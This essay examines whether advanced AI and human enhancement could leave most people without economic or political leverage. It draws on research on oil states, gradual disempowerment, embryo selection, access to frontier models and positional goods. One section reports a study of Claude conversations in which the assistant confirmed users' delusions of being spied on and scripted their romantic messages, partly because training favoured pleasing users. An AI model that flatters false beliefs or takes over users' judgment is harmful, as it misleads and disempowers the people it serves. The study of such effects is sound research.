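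Political scientists disagree about whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons can't separate the effect of oil from older differences between countries. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

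Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over revenue that foreign companies had been keeping. This fits the proposed mechanism rather well, since the money has to reach rulers before it can free them from relying on taxpayers. But it also means the evidence for a link comes from only a few decades. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm.

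Some autocrats in oil-rich countries have provided for their people far better than others. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had natural resource income of a little over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

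Kuwait is perhaps the closest existing case to the accountant's situation. Most employed Kuwaiti citizens work for the state, which also pays for their healthcare and education, and foreigners do most of the other work. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, and most of the benefits depend on citizenship. But before 2024 Kuwait had an elected parliament for about sixty years, with interruptions, and it lived on oil the whole time.

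The comparison with oil understates the danger in some ways. Oil states still need people to staff their offices and armies, and oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Advanced AI might remove the need for people in both, and it is unlikely to run out.

In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Oil in the ground belongs to whoever controls the land, but an AI model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better or cheaper one. If competition stays strong, AI companies may have to pass most of the gains on to their customers, leaving less rent for anyone to live on. The leading AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China, and the United States at least was a democracy long before AI made anyone rich.

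Norway, the usual example of a democracy that handled oil well, is less reassuring than it seems because its government gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults work and pay tax. No country has yet tested whether a democracy lasts when its citizens produce almost nothing that the state needs.

### Losing influence step by step

Drago and Laine write mostly about powerful people and organisations with bad incentives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose its influence even if nobody intended it and every AI system did roughly what its users asked. It examines the economy, culture and the state, which serve human interests partly because they can't run without people.

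People steer the economy by working and spending. As AI replaces workers, a smaller share of spending comes from wages, and firms make more of what other firms and governments want. At first people may live better than before and lose influence only relative to the rest of the economy. The loss becomes absolute if AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, so that they can no longer meet their needs.

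Culture has also depended on people, since until recently only they could create and pass on stories, beliefs and customs. Beliefs that badly harmed their followers tended to lose support. AI systems can produce and spread ideas without living by them, so an idea could spread even if it was bad for people. States would need fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and citizens might find it harder to understand or challenge laws that AI systems helped to write and apply.

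Each of these changes can make the others worse. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Weaker rules and friendlier opinion let them replace workers faster, which leaves workers with less money and fewer unions to help them resist. People now often use their influence in one system to correct another, as when they vote for laws that restrain companies, but this fails if they are losing influence in every system at once.

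Competition speeds up this process. A firm that keeps human managers when its rivals' AI systems decide faster and better will lose customers, and a country that refuses to automate may fall behind its neighbours. Owners and ministers face the same pressure to delegate decisions to AI, so they could lose control too. The writer Fernando Borretti makes a similar claim about elites.

The scenario assumes a long stretch of steady progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out about several such accounts. People would still have leverage for much of that time. If AI had replaced half of all workers, the other half could still strike, and a backlash might slow or stop the process well before anyone's influence had disappeared. The scenario therefore requires either automation that moves faster than the backlash or a public that doesn't mind what is happening until it is too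 late.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only if they have no realistic way to take those decisions back. People may keep both the right to reclaim them and the institutions needed to do so. By that standard, the accountant has not permanently lost her political agency if a new government could change how the AI systems work and who controls them.

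### How a rich elite could withdraw

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes a harsher outcome, which he presents as unlikely. He compares it with feudalism. A medieval lord held enormous power over his peasants, but he couldn't grow his own food, and he lived among the stewards, clerks and blacksmiths who ran his estate. Custom and need tied him to these people. An owner of advanced robots would have no such ties, and Carvalho thinks shared identity and sympathy would weaken once the rich no longer had to deal with anyone else.

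He imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays wages, buys food and clothing, and pays several kinds of tax. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make household robots that would grow its food and build its houses. It would sell nothing and hire nobody, so the state would have no transactions to tax. The elite would therefore have no material reason to support a basic income, and the government might have trouble funding one.

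The robot household is the least convincing part of the account. Making robots takes chips, metals and machine tools from thousands of specialised suppliers, and a family that made everything itself would be much poorer than one that traded. Carvalho acknowledges that the rich might trade among themselves, but a government could tax those trades. It could also tax land and factories, whether or not their owners sold anything.

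Carvalho's worry about unrest has better evidence. He cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce it. If elites shared power because they feared unrest, easier ways of controlling it would weaken that motive even before machines took all the jobs. Carvalho also expects some people to lose interest in politics as AI offers them virtual worlds more attractive than the real one.

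### Would votes and laws be enough?

But people without economic leverage often do quite well. Pensioners can't strike, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. Children and people with severe disabilities have even less to bargain with, but laws and courts protect them too. This suggests that how governments treat people depends partly on moral beliefs and legal rights, not only on what those people can produce.

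Pensioners do have the backing of workers, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. The accountant would lack that backing, but she would belong to the great majority of voters, whereas pensioners are a minority almost everywhere. As long as elections decide who governs, a party that proposed to stop providing for nearly the whole electorate would lose.

Providing for people would also cost little if output had grown a hundredfold, because a government could then pay for everything its country consumes today with about 1% of that output. A rival that spent nothing on its people would therefore gain very little, which weighs against Drago and Laine's fear that countries which spend on their people will fall behind countries that don't.

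It remains uncertain whether governments would still have to accept the result of an election. Judges, police officers, soldiers and clerks enforce a constitution, and Kapp failed because too many of them refused to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs, a leader who ignored an election would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Laine notes that fewer people would have to go along with a military action, but also that whoever holds authority over an AI army could control it more tightly. He is unsure whether coups would become easier overall.

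The reply also applies to only part of the world. According to Laine, about 13% of people live in liberal democracies and 27% in closed autocracies. Votes and courts might well protect people in Norway, but a government that already ignores its citizens would find it easier to keep ignoring them.

### Handing judgment to AI

People can also lose agency while they still have jobs and votes, by letting AI make decisions they would otherwise have made themselves. The best data on this come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

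They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered by this definition. Because the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, or whether a conversation could plausibly have this effect.

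They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and checked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret. The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

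| What the AI could distort | A severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user relies on the AI for moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Mild cases were much more common, with each type appearing in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

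In some of the severe cases, users asked Claude for every message to send to a romantic interest, and Claude told them the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait. Some users who had sent such messages later told Claude that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". In other severe cases, Claude assured users that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. Most people who acted on false beliefs went on believing them, which is one reason the researchers think their count of actual harm is too low.

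The percentages are rough. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases, which matter most here. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether anyone became more dependent over the months.

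The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether this was because Claude had changed, users had grown more willing to confide in it, or different people were leaving ratings.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Training AI to please users in the short run could therefore push it towards taking over their judgments. But in a separate test on 360 invented prompts, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training neither strongly rewarded nor strongly penalised such behaviour. The favourable ratings could also mean that people like having someone else decide, which may not be a loss if they would still endorse the choice later.

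Sharma and colleagues suggest how these private habits could affect society. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams mostly pass on what the AI suggests, a growing amount of important work will reflect values that nobody on the team holds. The study offers no evidence that this is happening yet, and judging by its figures on software, this seems uncommon in the kind of work people use Claude for most.

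Cosmos Institute's *Authors vs. Characters* predicts a class divide between "authors," who think with AI, and "characters," who let AI think through them. A radiologist who studies a scan before checking what the model found is an author, and one who simply accepts the model's reading is a character. The second radiologist may look more productive, and she may not notice that she is following the AI, because its suggestions feel like her own next thought.

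The essay takes seriously the objection that people have always relied on others to think for them, as when passengers let a pilot land the plane or parents choose for their children. The Cosmos Institute answers that legitimate authority can be questioned, corrected and eventually outgrown. A child grows up to be her parents' equal, but a user can ask an AI assistant for advice every day for ten years without getting any better at judging it. This contrast seems right for an assistant that only gives answers, but much less so for a demanding AI tutor, which the essay gives as an example of good use.

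Keeping a skill can also preserve what the essay calls standing, the position from which a person can refuse, challenge or teach. A hospital can more easily overrule a radiologist who can't read scans than one who can. Similarly, voters who can't judge a policy without asking an AI system keep the right to vote but lose some of the ability to use it. In a society that no longer needs their labor, the vote may be most of the influence they have left.

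Carvalho thinks that such skills could disappear faster than AI improves. Suppose an AI system goes from beating half of human programmers to beating 85% of them. Some students will decide that programming is no longer worth learning, so the next generation will have fewer good programmers, and the same system may beat 95% of that generation's programmers. Firms then have more reason to automate, and students have even less reason to learn. The argument works best for skills that people learn mainly to earn a living. The Cosmos Institute observes that people still run marathons in a world with cars, but it expects good judgment to be harder to keep up, because people lose it too slowly to notice and currently get more credit for being fast.

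## Could unequal access to AI or enhancement divide people into castes?

Members of a caste inherit their rank, usually marry one another and can't leave. Even the very unequal society that Trammell and Patel describe might not have castes, since an owner could still lose a fortune and an outsider could marry into wealth. Some writers expect firmer boundaries, because rich parents might buy their children better genes or brain implants, or the best AI might be available only to people with enough money or the right citizenship.

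### Silver's two species

The Princeton geneticist Lee Silver described a biological caste system in his book *Remaking Eden* (1997). *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998) retells the scenario, set in the United States in 2350. A tenth of Americans are "GenRich", carrying synthetic genes that laboratories have added over many generations. They run the economy, the media and the entertainment industry. The other nine-tenths, the "Naturals", do low-paid service jobs and manual labor, and their schools teach them little beyond the skills for that work.

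In this scenario, a few Natural families in the 22nd and 23rd centuries still save enough to buy their children into the upper class. But each generation of GenRich children receives further improvements, so the price of catching up keeps rising. By 2350 hardly any Naturals join the GenRich, and the two classes rarely intermarry. Most mixed couples are infertile, and biologists expect the classes to be separate species by the year 3000.

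Silver thought governments would struggle to prevent this. They can control nuclear weapons because a bomb costs billions and needs rare materials, but a small business could run a genetics clinic. If one country banned the treatment, parents would go to another.

His economic argument has held up better than his genetics. He assumed that humans have 100,000 genes and that scientists would know what each one does within about thirty years. The real number is closer to 20,000, and differences in intelligence come from thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect, so no clinic could make someone a good scientist by inserting a short list of genes.

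### What embryo selection can do

Companies now sell something more modest. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produce several embryos. A company reads each embryo's DNA and predicts its traits by adding up the small effects of many variants, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. The expected gain over picking one at random is:

gain = i × r × σ

The selection intensity, i, is how far the best of the group is above the group's average, in standard deviations, and is about 1.54 for ten embryos. The accuracy, r, is the correlation between the predicted and actual trait among siblings. The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the trait among children of the same parents. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, and the variance among siblings is about half the population's, so σ is 15/√2, or about 10.6 points.

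With ten embryos and an accuracy of 0.3, the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 5 IQ points. The selected child would have roughly a 63% chance of scoring higher than an unselected sibling.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain at accuracy 0.3 | Gain at accuracy 0.45 | Gain at accuracy 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 points | 2.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 5.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 4.9 points | 7.3 points | 9.3 points |
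| 20 | 5.9 points | 8.9 points | 11.3 points |

The last column is close to a ceiling for current methods. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, estimates that common genetic variants explain at least 33% of the variation in intelligence scores. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 (the square root of 0.33), from which Gwern derives an upper bound of 9 points for the best of ten embryos. A more sceptical blog post, The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, simulated 100,000 families on deliberately generous assumptions and found a gain of 6 points. Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain, and many couples get far fewer than ten from a cycle of IVF.

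The companies' numbers sound larger. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that Nucleus, a start-up backed by Peter Thiel's investment fund, projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, describes this as a gap between a couple's embryos and notes that fertility doctors and geneticists advise caution. If it is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, the top embryo is only about 7 points above the average one. A gain of that size would require an accuracy of around 0.44, which is optimistic but below the ceiling.

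Most parents also care about things other than IQ. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026), Nucleus screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts height, body mass index and eye color. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that the benefit depends on how parents weigh the results. A couple who choose the embryo with the lowest risk of heart disease will usually give up most of the possible IQ gain.

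The price of IVF and embryo testing does exclude most people. Live Science (2026) reports that Nucleus and Herasight test embryos for intelligence. It puts one IVF cycle in the United States at tens of thousands of dollars, which Medicaid doesn't cover, and testing at thousands more. A commenter on the forum post *The practical guide to superbabies* says Herasight's standard product costs $50,000 and a version without IQ screening costs $20,000. The commenter dislikes this but expects prices to fall. For now, as D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring*, some families are buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

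Whether such an advantage could build up into a caste depends a lot on whom the children marry. Suppose a family gains 5 points by selection each generation. If its children marry people from families that don't select, their own children inherit only half of the accumulated advantage before selection adds another 5 points. The advantage grows from 5 points to 7.5, then to 8.75, and never passes 10. If the children marry only within the selecting group, it grows by 5 points each time and reaches 30 after six generations, or about 180 years. This assumes that the predictions stay accurate and that the group doesn't run out of useful genetic variation. Silver's classes likewise separated because GenRich parents pressed their children not to marry Naturals.

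Editing embryos might work faster than selecting them, because it could add variants that neither parent carries. But doctors would have to make many safe edits at once to change intelligence much, and the child would still take about twenty years to grow up. A child whose parents select an embryo today will look for work in the late 2040s. If AI does nearly all paid work by then, an extra 5 IQ points will add very little to what that person can earn.

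Drugs and implants could have an effect sooner because adults can use them, though neither does much for healthy people yet. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, reported that drugs typically improved scores on some laboratory task by 10–20%, but that their effects on real work were unclear. Brain implants are still medical devices. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials, which aim to let people with paralysis control computers by thought. In a 2023 Stanford study, a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly used an implant to produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

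An implant that connected healthy people directly to AI would also have to work better than a phone, which gives access to the same AI without surgery. Bostrom and Roache noted that computers and the internet had already improved people's effective thinking far more than any medical treatment.

### Who gains and who loses when some people are enhanced

An enhancement can harm, benefit or have no effect on people who don't have it. Height is mostly a positional good. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Human Genetic Enhancements* that parents might reasonably want a taller son, because tall men tend to earn more, but that nobody would be better off if everyone grew by two inches. A stronger immune system also benefits other people, because someone who rarely catches flu rarely passes it on.

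Intelligence is partly a positional good, which gives people an advantage over others, but it also has benefits that don't come at anyone's expense. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, argue that if it were purely positional, one person's gain would be matched by other people's losses, and money spent on increasing it would be wasted. But people enjoy a good memory or a creative mind whether or not others have one. Cleverer people might also solve some of society's problems, which would benefit everyone else. So the same few IQ points might help a girl enjoy difficult novels, win a university place that would otherwise have gone to a classmate, and later develop a drug that saves the classmate's life.

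Companies and parents may care most about university admission. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that start-ups such as Herasight press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. When children compete for university places, the benefit of buying such a service depends on other parents not buying it.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan has emphasised the opposite effect. In an interview quoted in The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012), he compares enhancement with computers and literacy, which are worth more to each person when others have them too. The only literate person in the world would have some advantage, but would benefit far less from reading than someone living among billions of readers. Enhanced people would therefore have a selfish reason to want enhancement to spread, at least for abilities that help people work together.

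Cheap enhancements might even narrow existing gaps. Bostrom and Sandberg cite tentative evidence from drug studies that people with weaker abilities are easier to improve, because the brains of the most able may already work close to their biological best. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, give the example of the pocket calculator, which helps people who are bad at arithmetic more than people who are good at it. The effect on inequality depends greatly on whether an enhancement is as cheap as caffeine or as expensive as a good school. Bostrom and Roache suggest that governments might find it worthwhile to subsidise enhancement for poor people, as they do education.

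As an enhancement spreads, life may get worse for the last people without it. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane imagine that most people become better at thinking, communicating and coordinating, and then build an economy that relies on those abilities. Anyone without the enhancement could take part only at a basic level or not at all, and would be "in effect" newly disabled. Literacy had a similar effect, since being unable to read mattered much less when few people could. The excluded might be quite comfortable. Buchanan and his colleagues compare them to a wheelchair user who has enough money but can't enter a courthouse, and who can rightly call that unjust.

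Wider access would solve most of the problem Silver describes, in which a minority forms a privileged caste. But it could leave the newly disabled, the minority who still lacked access, even more excluded, so the two problems need different remedies.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives another reason to doubt that enhanced people would form a stable upper class. In *Enhancement and obsolescence*, he describes an "enhanced rat race" in which each generation outcompetes the one before. Parents can't update a child's genes after birth, so someone with the best genes available in 2040 could lose out to people with ordinary enhancements from 2060. Sparrow says this depends on how fast the technology improves, whether people can upgrade themselves, and how much the advantages depend on being ahead of others. If he is right, enhanced people would eventually lose their status to younger people,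 which would be unpleasant for them but wouldn't create a caste system.

### Would enhanced people still be equals?

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002), in *We will undermine the principle of equality*, worried less about rich parents buying an advantage than about the effect on equal rights. He argued that we give human beings rights because they share certain characteristics, such as language, reason and consciousness. We don't let chimpanzees vote, even though most of their DNA is the same as ours. Equality therefore depends on humans being a fairly uniform species, and separate classes of enhanced and unenhanced people would undermine it.

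Fukuyama (2004) wrote in *Transhumanism* that everyone has a human essence that outweighs differences in skin color, beauty and intelligence, and that people who try to improve human nature are modifying that essence. He warned that equality might be the first thing lost, because superior beings might claim superior rights.

The magazine Reason replied that political equality has never depended on biology. For most of history nobody was enhanced, yet kings, slaves, men and women had very different rights. This is a good objection to the idea that a uniform species guarantees equality, but Fukuyama could answer that equality still requires one. Reformers who argued against slavery or for votes for women could point out that the supposed natural differences were false or irrelevant. That would be harder if the differences were real and large.

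In *Transhumanism*, Bostrom (2004) challenges Fukuyama's idea of a human essence. The human gene pool is always changing, so biology doesn't provide a fixed essence. Fukuyama could define it broadly, perhaps as the capacity to act morally, but then a better memory or a longer life wouldn't remove it.

Making some people cleverer wouldn't by itself end equal moral status, the principle that each person's rights and interests count as much as anyone else's. Buchanan has argued that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can reason about how to act and can answer to others for it has full moral status, and being better at this doesn't bring more. Enhancing one person can't push another below the threshold, because it takes nothing away from the other person's abilities. Enhanced people would have higher status only if they crossed a further threshold, as far above persons as persons are above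 rats. Some philosophers think such beings are possible. If humans have higher status than rats because of their mental powers, these philosophers see no obvious reason why beings with much greater powers couldn't have higher status than humans.

An extra 5 or 10 IQ points from embryo selection would not come close to giving anyone a new kind of moral status. About a third of people have IQs outside the range from 85 to 115, so differences of more than 30 points are already common, and democracies still give everyone one vote. This reasoning is much less reassuring about beings that differ from us as much as we differ from chimpanzees. It also covers only what enhanced people would owe others, and they may not behave accordingly.

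In *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality*, the political scientist Joshua Foa Dienstag doubts that equality rests on individual abilities. Dienstag points out that no trait belongs to all humans and to no other creature. We give rights to people with severe brain injuries but not to computers that play brilliant chess. In a tradition that Dienstag traces to Aristotle and Rousseau, people are equal because they take part in relationships such as friendship, family and citizenship, which exist only while their members maintain them. Genetically modified people would be human enough to take part in these relationships. The danger is that they would withdraw from them, as a group of friends breaks up when some of them decide they are better than the rest.

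On this view, private schools and marriage only within one's own group could destroy equality even if the expensive genes did nothing. That fits the history of caste systems, which have rarely depended on real biological differences. But if equality depends on taking part, it gives little protection to people whom others have already shut out, and they need it most. Dienstag answers that equality is a political commitment that people have to keep renewing. That is probably true, but it leaves the outcome to whoever has the power to break the commitment.

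### Who gets the strongest AI?

Unequal access to AI does not depend on advances in biology, and it could matter within months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On October 28 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, while only selected users had access to the model.

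Neither restriction kept the public far behind for long. On June 9 Anthropic released to the public Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, though safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Three weeks after Carbon, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked third and matched Claude Fable 5.2 at coding for about half the cost per task. Anyone can also download and run open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. The leading open-weight model on December 3 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

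Money creates a wider gap in access than release dates do. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Someone with a $200-a-month subscription pays that much in a year. The real gap is a little smaller, because OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices and heavy subscribers can use more than they pay for. Even so, very few people outside a large company could spend $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days.

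These figures give some support to the argument in *Escape the Permanent Underclass* that people need each price level to reach the next. But that argument assumes that the levels stay fixed. As prices fall and open models improve, cheap plans come to offer what only expensive plans offered some months before, so a late starter doesn't have to climb every step. A late starter still loses in direct contests, where the value of AI, much like the value of height in dating, depends on what others have. A small firm can write good contracts with last year's model, but a trader using last year's model may lose money to one using this year's.

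### Do AI tools widen differences in skill?

Experiments conflict on whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more. In the study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, the least skilled agents gained the most, while the best became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. The AI assistant had learned from agents' past conversations, so its suggestions could help beginners do what the best agents did, but offered the best agents little that was new.

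Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the reverse in Kenya. They randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI mentor that used GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. After several months, the mentor had no average effect on business performance. Owners who had been doing well beforehand improved by roughly 15%, but those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Strong and weak performers had asked the mentor similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which advice they chose and how they carried it out.

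A support agent's question usually has a known answer, and a bad suggestion is fairly easy to notice. A struggling shopkeeper who gets AI advice to advertise more or cut her prices has to judge whether it makes sense for her shop. AI may therefore reduce gaps between people when it supplies the judgment, but widen them when users have to judge its advice themselves.

Studies of programmers disagree about whether AI helps novices or experienced developers more. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues pooled three randomised trials with 4,867 developers and found that those who used an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with larger gains for less experienced people. In a paper published in *Science* in 2026, Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated how much of the code on the website GitHub was written by AI up to the end of 2024, and found that experienced developers became more productive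 and tried new kinds of programming, while developers early in their careers showed no significant benefit. The trials are better evidence of cause and effect because access to the assistant was random. The GitHub study covers far more people in their normal work, but developers who chose to use AI may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

All four studies tested tools from 2024 or earlier, which mostly gave suggestions to a person who did the work. In 2026, AI agents often finish tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day. If the agent does the whole job, the gap should depend more on wealth than on talent, as Laine expects.

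### Countries on the periphery

Nationality is harder to change than wealth, and most people keep the one they were born with for life. In his Asterisk essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht argues that people in the AI industry are worrying about the wrong underclass, and that people in the 193 countries without a frontier AI developer are more at risk. Americans can vote, and their government can tax, regulate or even seize the leading AI companies. Those 193 countries have none of that control. Their workers may lose business to foreign-owned AI, and their governments can't tax the owners.

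Leicht thinks American companies and officials have reasons to serve Americans first. They worry about misuse, rivals who copy a model by training on its answers, and shortages of computing power. The first list of those given access to Mythos Preview included no foreign firms or governments, and Washington objected when Anthropic wanted to expand it. Leicht also reports that an executive order gave the US government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days, and that export controls the Trump administration used in a dispute with Anthropic effectively cut off access to Claude Fable 5 worldwide.

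By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. Leicht warns that the effects of a permanent two-month lag could quickly compound, but a constant delay doesn't compound by itself. If the leader's economy grew by 10% a year, a country following the same path two months late would always be about 1.6% behind. Even if the leader's economy doubled every year, the follower would be only 11% behind. The gap widens if the leader uses those two months to take something the follower can't get back, such as customers, patents or military secrets, or if the delay grows.

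Leicht argues that AI systems compete directly in hacking and financial trading, so no model is good enough if the opponent has a better one. He also expects it to become harder to stay close behind the leading developers, because training costs are rising and Chinese companies seem to be giving up on open models. The evidence that Chinese companies are doing so is mixed. Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship model private in November 2026, but Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month.

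Leicht fears that middle powers, such as the richer countries of Europe and East Asia, will make things worse for themselves. A government that fears dependence on foreign AI might require its offices to buy domestic AI. Firms that had to use the weaker product would then lose to foreign competitors and ask for protection of their own, until much of the economy was protected. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later rejoined world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries they wanted to catch up with. An ageing country that shut itself off from an AI boom would probably grow more slowly.

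Some countries without their own frontier AI still have bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes specialised memory, and Taiwan makes the chips themselves. Other countries could offer land and electricity for data centers in return for guaranteed access to the models that run there. Leicht admits that none of these advantages is permanent, and most poor countries have nothing comparable. In Trammell and Patel's account, these countries also lose their usual way of catching up once production no longer needs workers.

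Leicht thinks people in the richer countries on the periphery would keep getting wealthier and healthier at about the pace they are used to, and would live well by today's standards. He thinks this outcome looks acceptable only because we fail to imagine how extraordinary life could become in the countries at the center. People on the periphery would see that life from outside and have no say in where it was heading.

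## Why would low rank matter to people who have enough?

The former accountant and many people on Leicht's periphery would be comfortable. If they still have a complaint, it must be partly about how they stand compared with other people.

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930) divides human needs into absolute and relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever anyone else has. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs puts them above others. Keynes expected living standards in the leading countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century, which he thought might be enough to satisfy the absolute needs. He thought the desire for superiority might never be satisfied, because people need more to exceed the general level as it rises.

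This didn't worry Keynes much. He expected some people to go on chasing wealth but thought everyone else would stop applauding them. That could happen, and a trillionaire whom nobody admires has little status. But if wealth also brings power, people may defer to the rich without admiring them.

*Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (2019), a commentary that borrows Keynes's title, points out that people spend more and more on things like health care, which hardly anyone buys to feel superior. A new cancer drug meets an absolute need, just as food does, but nobody could have bought it in 1930. So what counts as enough can rise even when nobody is competing for status. If a ruling group had drugs that added twenty healthy years and the accountant didn't, she could complain about missing those years as well as about her lower rank.

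### Things that growth can't multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it clearly. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal concludes in *What is a positional good?* (2025) that Hirsch meant any scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, whether or not its value depends on others having less. A sea view fits this definition because nobody can make much more coastline, even though the view is just as beautiful if the neighbours have one too.

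Hirsch argued that once growth has given most people food, clothing and shelter, they start to want things that growth can't supply to everyone, such as quiet suburbs, unspoilt beaches and jobs at the top. If anyone may use such a good, it becomes crowded, as a beach does when enough tourists find it. If people have to buy it, the price rises until only the richest can afford it. And if employers choose who gets it, they ask for more qualifications, so people study longer for jobs that once required less education.

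Low rank can hurt even people who have no wish to feel superior. Suppose ten households want three seafront flats, and an accountant whose income is the third highest of the ten lives in one. If everyone's income rises tenfold, she can keep up with any rise in its rent or taxes. But if her income only doubles while the others' rises tenfold, she may have to give up the flat, even though she can buy twice as many factory-made goods.

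The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are limited in this way but thinks Hirsch drew needlessly gloomy conclusions. Lee seems right about many of Hirsch's examples, because a fixed supply matters only when there is no good substitute. For example, a faster train can bring more beaches within reach of a city. Positions of command, such as a presidency, are harder to replace because only a few people can hold them at once.

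### How everyone can spend more without anyone rising

The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977) explained Hirsch's argument with a crowd at a circus. One man stands on tiptoe to see better, and soon everyone is on tiptoe. The economist Robert H. Frank's *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) compares this kind of competition to an arms race, in which two countries each buy more weapons and neither becomes safer.

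For example, suppose two equally able students compete for one university place, which is worth $50,000 to either family. Suppose also that tutoring costs $10,000 and teaches only how to pass the entrance exam. If only one student has a tutor, that student wins. If both or neither do, each has an even chance. The table gives the first family's average gain after paying for any tutoring.

| | Second family doesn't pay | Second family pays |
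|---|---|---|
| First family doesn't pay | $25,000 | $0 |
| First family pays | $40,000 | $15,000 |

Each family does better by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay even if neither envies the other. Each still has an even chance but is $10,000 worse off than if neither had paid.

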